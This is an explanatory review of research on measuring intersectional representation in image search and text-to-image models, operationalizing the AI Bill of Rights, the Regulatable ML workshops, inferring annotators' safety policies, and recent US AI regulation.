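- CLIP-clip removes the parts of CLIP's embeddings that carry the most information about gender.
- CLIP-debias adds learned tokens to the query to make gender harder to predict.
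- Post-hoc bias mitigation predicts each person's gender and selects equal numbers.
- PATHS uses a special embedding meant to capture many kinds of human diversity. Its code was not public, so Oesterling and colleagues ran its selection step, known as MMR, on ordinary CLIP embeddings. The experiments therefore don't test PATHS itself.

In one test on UTKFace, the target was 10% representation for each of the ten combinations of two genders and five racial categories. The table gives averages over the ten queries, with similarity to the query measured relative to ordinary search.

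| Method | Women | Smallest and largest combination | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 32.2% | 1.4% to 21.2% | 1.00 |
| MMR | 35.4% | 2.6% to 28.8% | 0.80 |
| CLIP-clip | 39.0% | 1.8% to 23.2% | 0.78 |
| Post-hoc bias mitigation | 41.4% | 1.2% to 19.8% | 0.94 |
| CLIP-debias | 51.2% | 3.8% to 20.4% | 0.85 |
| MOPR, linear functions | 50.0% | 7.0% to 13.0% | 0.90 |
| MOPR, decision trees | 49.6% | 8.8% to 11.0% | not reported |

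CLIP-debias showed the original problem. It nearly balanced gender, but men and women in the racial category "Others" each made up only about 4% of the results. MOPR did much better, but it had the advantage of using race labels and optimizing the measure used for the comparison, while three of the methods it was compared with targeted only gender. With linear functions, MOPR's results were exactly 20% each race and 50% each gender, but 7% Asian women and 13% Asian men. Oesterling and colleagues present this as balance across intersections, but linear functions only guarantee balance on single attributes. MOPR came closer to intersectional balance with decision trees.

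MOPR was also fast, taking 1.6 seconds to run ten rounds for 50 images, while MMR took 267 seconds. With FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, gender and age, as the reference, MOPR brought MPR close to zero on UTKFace. Gaps remained on CelebA and Occupations, perhaps because some of their labels were classifier estimates.

### From search results to generated images

An image generator has no fixed database, so an auditor has to sample images from it. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 images for each prompt, such as "a portrait photo of a CEO". They cropped the largest face in each image and used classifiers built on CLIP embeddings to label its gender, age and race. They scored the images by comparing these labels with those in the FairFace dataset, and resampled the images 100 times to see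 how much the score varied. Scores computed with deeper decision trees required more images for the same precision.

The main tests covered three open models, Stable Diffusion v1.4, v2.1 and SDXL. For the prompt "terrorist", SDXL scored 0.47 when the tree could use one attribute and 0.79 when it could combine three, and the tree split on male, Indian and Middle Eastern. For "thug", Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 0.81 with one attribute, Black, and only 0.84 with three. An auditor can see from the tree's questions which attributes to examine, which the score alone wouldn't show. Four newer models did no better overall, although two of them have identical scores for four of the six traits, which suggests a copying error.

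These models are now old, but later audits found similar gaps. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that, on average, 69% of the 24 attribute combinations almost never appeared in response to neutral prompts. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces, a quarter of the share expected from population figures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of 3,200 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, also found interactions between gender and skin tone that checking each separately would have missed.

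### Training a generator to lower its score

Jung and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 to reduce its MPR. Training only against the current largest gap worked badly, because the model could fix gender, move on to race and then lose its progress on gender. They therefore kept the 32 most recent functions and 32 most recent images in memory, and minimized

L = L_MPR + λ L_img

L_MPR adds up the gaps for all the stored functions. L_img penalizes images that differ from what the original model would have produced, as measured by CLIP and another image model, DINO.

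They evaluated the result on seven professions. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Model | MPR, gender | MPR, gender, age and race | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned for MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

FairDiffusion, which targets only gender, left most of the combined gap in place. Fine-tuning for MPR cut the combined score by 87% and barely changed the CLIP score. There was still a trade-off, since raising λ from 0.5 to 1 improved the CLIP score from 0.300 to 0.306 but worsened MPR from 0.252 to 0.335. The paper wrongly describes both as improving. CLIP scores are also a poor measure of visual quality and can miss flaws such as distorted hands. And if the same classifiers label the faces in training and in testing, the generator may partly learn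 to produce faces that get the right labels from those classifiers.

### Whose proportions?

MPR can measure equal representation, where every group gets the same share, or proportional representation, where shares follow some real population. The two differ only in the reference, and the mathematics doesn't determine which reference is appropriate. If 28% of the images for "CEO" show women, the gap for women is 0 against Kay's workforce figure and 0.22 against an equal split.

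Oesterling and colleagues call the choice of dataset and attributes social and political. They warn that a biased reference dataset biases the results, and recommend choosing it with the people the system serves. Jung and colleagues add that the right reference can depend on the prompt. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, which would have scored well against a reference with equal representation. Jung and colleagues use the example of the ENIAC, an early computer programmed by six women. FairDiffusion's images of ENIAC programmers differed by 0.03 from an equal split, but by 0.32 from a reference taken from Google's image results. The second score suggests that Google's results did not show only women, as Jung and colleagues assume, because an even split differs from an all-women reference by 50 percentage points. A reference taken from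 a search engine can also carry the bias that MPR is supposed to detect.

These replies make the choice of target visible but don't settle it. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found that researchers rarely defend their targets, whether equal or proportional. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes stating the target openly and logging it so that others can inspect it, which seems the least an auditor should ask for.

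There is also a legal objection in the United States. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, note that the Supreme Court, in a case about university admissions, called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". They argue that a public body that required AI companies to meet demographic targets might also be compelling speech, but that measuring outputs to investigate bias is probably lawful. On that reasoning, a public body could report an MPR score more safely than it could set a maximum score.

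### Labels that nobody can verify

MPR requires a label for every face. Jung and colleagues' classifiers were 98% accurate for gender, 95% for age and 77% for race on FairFace photographs. Errors matter most for the combinations of attributes that MPR is meant to protect, because mislabeling a few members of a large group can greatly change a small group's measured share. Jung and colleagues say their categories, including two genders, oversimplify people's identities. Both papers acknowledge that inferring such attributes is ethically contested, but neither offers a fix for these problems.

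A generated face has no real person behind it whose identity could confirm a race label. Mucher and colleagues had two researchers label the apparent race of people in 300 generated images. Their agreement was 0.786, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With an AI classifier included, agreement on the Hispanic category was only 0.463. An auditor could report MPR under several sets of labels and be suspicious of a gap that appears in only one of them.

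### Reading an MPR score

When the score is high, an auditor can use the function that produced it to identify the group that departs most from the chosen reference. A low score means that no function in the chosen family shows a large gap, so a group that the labels leave out could still be missing entirely. A low score also applies only to the queries tested. MPR ignores the order of results, so a search engine could put all the women at the bottom of the page and keep the same score.

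Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. The original model's gender score is 1.18, but a decision tree coded 1 and −1 can score at most 1 against an evenly split reference, so that table must use a different scale from the one for traits. Jung and colleagues describe a statistical test for whether a generator meets a limit set by policymakers, but, as Smith and colleagues note, they don't propose a limit, so an auditor who wants a pass or fail result has to get the limit from another source.

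MPR computed from demographic labels also doesn't measure how the images portray people, so it wouldn't detect a generator that showed the right number of Black women but gave them all nearly the same face. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 departed further from US census figures than two other models, yet produced the widest range of skin tones. In all three models, images of people classified as Black resembled one another more than images of other groups did.

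## Interpretability in audits and regulation: the AI Bill of Rights paper, the workshops and safety rules (2024 to 2026)

In July 2024, the same month as the first MPR paper, Oesterling and three co-authors released *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024), a guide for developers who want to follow the Blueprint but don't read machine learning papers. It describes methods for meeting each of the Blueprint's five principles. Oesterling and Usha Bhalla contributed equally and again decided the order of their names by coin flip. The other authors are Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University and Lakkaraju. The four call it a working paper and invite comments, including on gaps in the policy itself.

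For each principle, they describe existing methods, what changes for generative AI, what a developer should report, and where research falls short. The table gives examples.

| Principle | Methods | What to report | Gap in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Consulting the people affected, training on adversarial examples, testing before and after release | Possible harms, data sources, test results | Generative models still state falsehoods as facts |
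| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Choosing a fairness definition, then adjusting the data, the training or the outputs | Sensitive attributes used, performance for each group | No agreed way to trade fairness against accuracy |
| Data privacy | Differential privacy, machine unlearning | Kinds of data held, whether unlearning is exact or approximate | Unlearning guarantees cover few types of model |
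| Notice and explanation | Readable models, post hoc explanations | How the developer produced the explanations, and how valid they are | Explanations rarely come with a measure of their own error |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Letting users choose a person, having the system defer when uncertain | When users can ask for a person, and that person's training | Little is known about how the option changes people's behavior |

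Oesterling and colleagues treat generative AI unevenly. They give it one sentence in discussing human alternatives, where they write that it changes nothing. In discussing discrimination, they warn that most fairness measures evaluate predictions about people and may not suit generated text or images. The 2025 version of MPR partly fills this gap.

### Notice and Explanation

Under this principle, people should know when an automated system contributes to a decision about them, and should get an explanation of how and why it did. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know whether a recruiter read their resume or a hiring algorithm put it at the bottom of a list. Developers should also document how the system behaves and who is responsible for it.

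The Blueprint doesn't prescribe a method of explanation, but Oesterling and colleagues describe two. A developer can use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a logistic regression or a small decision tree. The developer can also keep a complex model and explain it post hoc, usually by approximating its behavior with something simpler, either near one case or overall.

Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, subtracts 2 for living in a certain neighborhood, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant from that neighborhood with an income of $50,000 and two missed payments gets 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 points and no loan. Anyone can read this model. If the lender used a large neural network, the applicant would need a post hoc explanation, which commonly takes one of two forms:

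- A feature importance explanation scores the influence of each input. Here the scores would be +10 for income, −6 for missed payments and −2 for the neighborhood.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse the decision. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would qualify with $10,000 more income, which is also true here.

With the counterfactual, the applicant knows what to do next. The counterfactual is also easier to check than a ranking of features by importance, because the lender can enter the higher income and see whether the model approves the loan. Nobody knows the true importance of each feature in a complex model, so researchers test rankings indirectly, for example by changing the top-ranked features and measuring how much the output changes.

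### The case for explanations, and the cautions

Oesterling and colleagues argue that people can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Told the reasons, the rejected applicant might discover that one of the missed payments was a clerical error. Explanations can also expose bias, as SpLiCE did with swimwear and women. They can support human review too. A doctor who knows that a clinic's heart disease model is biased against a group can check its explanation before accepting the result.

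Some forms of explanation expose more bias than others. In the loan example, the feature importance scores show the penalty for the applicant's neighborhood, which may stand in for race. The advice to earn $10,000 more is accurate but does not show that penalty, even though the applicant would have been approved at their current income if they lived elsewhere. A lender could therefore give every applicant an accurate explanation and still conceal discrimination.

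The working paper also details what can go wrong with explanations. Post hoc explanations are approximations and may not be faithful to the model, and a developer can use adversarial techniques to make them misleading. They seldom include a measure of uncertainty, so a user can't tell a good one from a bad one. Even a faithful explanation can be useless, such as one that highlights every pixel of an X-ray. It's also unclear whether the reasoning a language model writes out reflects what it computed.

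Explanations can also make people too trusting. Oesterling and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani as finding that an explanation, even a misleading one, can raise trust in a system almost tenfold. The effect may differ in size in other settings, but it is a problem for a rule that requires explanations. People who trust a system too much are less likely to ask for human review, which is the Blueprint's fifth principle.

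Explanations can also conflict with the other principles. Each explanation reveals something about the model, so a malicious user who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct it and recover information about its training data. Deletion requests can invalidate an explanation. If the lender updates its model after deleting some records and the pass mark rises to 5 points, the applicant who earned another $10,000 is refused again. Fairness can require a more complex model, which is harder to explain, and forcing a model to use simple rules may make it rely more on sensitive attributes.

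Some of these problems affect only post hoc explanations, which raises the question of whether a lender needs a complex model. Oesterling and colleagues first write that readable models "may not be as accurate" as complex ones, but in the next paragraph they state the difference as a fact. Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 article they cite, argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. For loans or bail, it seems reasonable to require the developer to show that a complex model is accurate enough to justify the loss of readability.

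### Whether reports and audits resolve the conflicts

The proposed remedy is a standard report on each system, which the developer updates for as long as the system is in use. It would cover the type of model, the training data, the intended uses and users, and test results on several datasets, including measures of fairness and privacy. For explanations, it would state the method, its validity and the range over which the advice holds. In the paper's example, a loan applicant needs to earn $10,000 to $15,000 more, "not more or less". A lender that found such an upper limit should probably fix the model, since earning too much is a strange reason to refuse a loan.

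Developers would test their own systems, and outside auditors would then verify the results, publish their findings and examine uses the developers hadn't considered. If a system failed an outside test, its provider would have to tell users and fix it, possibly by withdrawing it. Oesterling and colleagues expect that people who know a system's weaknesses can decide whether to use it, avoid it or ask for a human.

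This would help with some of the conflicts. An auditor bound by confidentiality can examine a model closely without publishing details that would help an attacker. A report that states an explanation method's error might also reduce misplaced trust, if people read it.

Other conflicts would remain. Reporting a model's performance for each racial group requires data on race, which creates the conflict between fairness and privacy that Oesterling and colleagues describe. They also cite Oesterling's 2023 work on how deletions from one group can make a model unfair. A report can record that unfairness but can't determine how much of it is acceptable. Informed choice works best for someone comparing several lenders, and a defendant whose judge uses a risk score has no such alternatives. The working paper leaves developers and policymakers to decide which principle takes priority, though it acknowledges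 that developers won't adopt a reporting standard without regulation and enforcement.

### The Regulatable ML workshops

Oesterling has also worked on these questions through Regulatable ML, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. It aims to bring together researchers and policy experts to identify problems in turning regulations into algorithms, including conflicts between rules.

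Regulatable ML (2023) lists Oesterling as a reviewer for the December 2023 workshop in New Orleans, and NeurIPS's *Regulatable ML* entry for that year does not list them among the ten organizers. According to Regulatable ML (2024), Oesterling and Bhalla were two of the five student organizers in 2024, and the core team was Jiaqi Ma, Chirag Agarwal, Sarah Tan and Lakkaraju. The NeurIPS list of workshops for December 2025 names nine organizers for Regulatable ML, including all four members of the 2024 core team but not Oesterling.

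The 2024 workshop took place in Vancouver on December 15. Yoshua Bengio spoke about why and how to regulate the most advanced AI, Rumman Chowdhury about red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and Reva Schwartz about a US government program for testing how people use AI in practice. The panel included officials from Singapore and Canada. One contributed talk was about automating checks against the EU AI Act, and another was about zero-knowledge proofs for fair decision trees. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company could in principle prove that its model meets a fairness condition while keeping the model secret, which would ease one of the conflicts described in the working paper. Posters in NeurIPS's 2024 *Regulatable ML* program included one on how unlearning can affect fairness and another on manipulating explanations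 that trace a model's output to its training data.

By 2025 the Regulatable ML workshop focused more on AI agents and outside checks. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) invited work on independent audits, "safety labels" for AI systems, and liability for harm caused by agents.

### Finding out what annotators mean by "unsafe"

An auditor who checks a language model against a safety policy needs to know what the policy means in practice. Much of that meaning comes from annotators, the people or AI models who label examples as safe or unsafe. Developers train and test their models on these labels, but annotators often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to find out what they disagree about. Oesterling, the first author, did the work at Apple, where all six co-authors are based.

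They distinguish three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

- Operational failure means that an annotator misunderstood the task or carried it out badly, which calls for better instructions and quality control.
- Policy ambiguity means that the wording allows more than one reading, so the developer should clarify it.
- Value pluralism means that annotators hold different views about what is harmful. The developer then has to decide how to take those views into account.

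Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which treats all three alike. They could ask annotators for their reasons, but this is expensive, and both people and language models can give reasons that don't match how they decided.

Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels and call the result an annotator policy model. To build the list of concepts, they had GPT-4o extract safety-related words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and AI responses. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts. They used embeddings to mark each concept as present or absent in each text, with about ten present on average. The concepts are supposed to record only facts, such as a mention of a weapon, and leave the judgment to the annotator.

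Finally, they fit a readable model to each annotator's labels. One version is a logistic regression:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + Σ w_j c_j), with every w_j ≥ 0

Here c_j is 1 if concept j is present and 0 if not, w_j is its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability. Suppose b = −2, "weapon" has a weight of 1.5 and "instructions" has a weight of 1.2. A text with only "weapon" then has a 38% probability of being unsafe, and a text with both has a 67% probability. The other version learns rules such as "weapon AND instructions" and labels a text unsafe if any rule applies.

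As in SpLiCE, weights can't be negative, so a text counts as safe unless some concept makes it unsafe. This prevents silly rules such as "text is safe if it mentions food", but it also means the logistic version can't directly represent an annotator who thinks a medical context excuses a mention of drugs.

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models' labels for WildGuardMix and the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails examples. The table shows how well the rule-based version predicted the labels. "Unsafe found" is the share of the annotator's unsafe labels that the rules also marked unsafe.

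| Annotator | BeaverTails accuracy | Unsafe found | WildGuardMix accuracy | Unsafe found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Dataset's own labels | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy is above 80%. The logistic version exceeds 80% for three of the five language models on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix. The low share of unsafe labels that the method finds is a bigger concern, because a rule it missed could be the one that explains a disagreement.

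The method did well in a test where Oesterling and colleagues knew the right answer. They used GPT-4o as two annotators, telling the first to treat weapons as safe and the second to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the first annotator's model relied on drug concepts and the second's on weapon concepts. In another test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that an annotator's model had relied on, and in most cases the model correctly predicted the annotator's new label. Oesterling and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts caused the original labels. However, GPT-4o may also have made the texts safer in other ways, and sometimes it just added a disclaimer. Comparing these edits with edits made without using the annotator's model would help to show whether the concepts were the cause.

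They then studied human raters using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. They fit rules to each rater's labels and compared them with rules fit to safety experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as policy ambiguity.

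They looked for differences in values by comparing rules fit to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters, unlike those with a high school education or less, objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. These examples are suggestive, but with only 350 conversations, a rule with three or four conditions may apply to very few of them. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using the group results to predict what any individual thinks.

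The researchers acknowledge that the method shows what annotators disagree about but not why. They assigned each pattern to a source of disagreement themselves. A rater who objects to a friendly reply to a hateful user may have misread the task or believe that friendliness is the wrong response. A developer would still need to ask some raters for their reasons, but could use the rules to choose which raters to ask and about which conversations.

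Oesterling and colleagues also suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the combined model flags anything that any group considers harmful. This could only make a policy stricter, so it would not help a group that finds the majority too strict, such as people whose ordinary speech gets marked as offensive.

### What the law requires now

The Blueprint never had legal force. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold studied its first year in *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024) and quote its statement that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". They found that only five of 15 federal departments had mentioned it in public documents. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but often for other reasons, such as complying with earlier executive orders.

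President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Oesterling and co-authors describe as building on the Blueprint, bound federal agencies. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, through an order published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms the revocation. This didn't change the Blueprint's legal position, since the Blueprint had always been voluntary.

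Illinois has since gone further than California and New York by requiring independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the largest AI developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have followed their published safety framework and met the law's reporting rules. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this, but the audit provisions don't require evidence about how a model works internally. An auditor would therefore have reason to examine such evidence mainly if the developer's framework relied on it.
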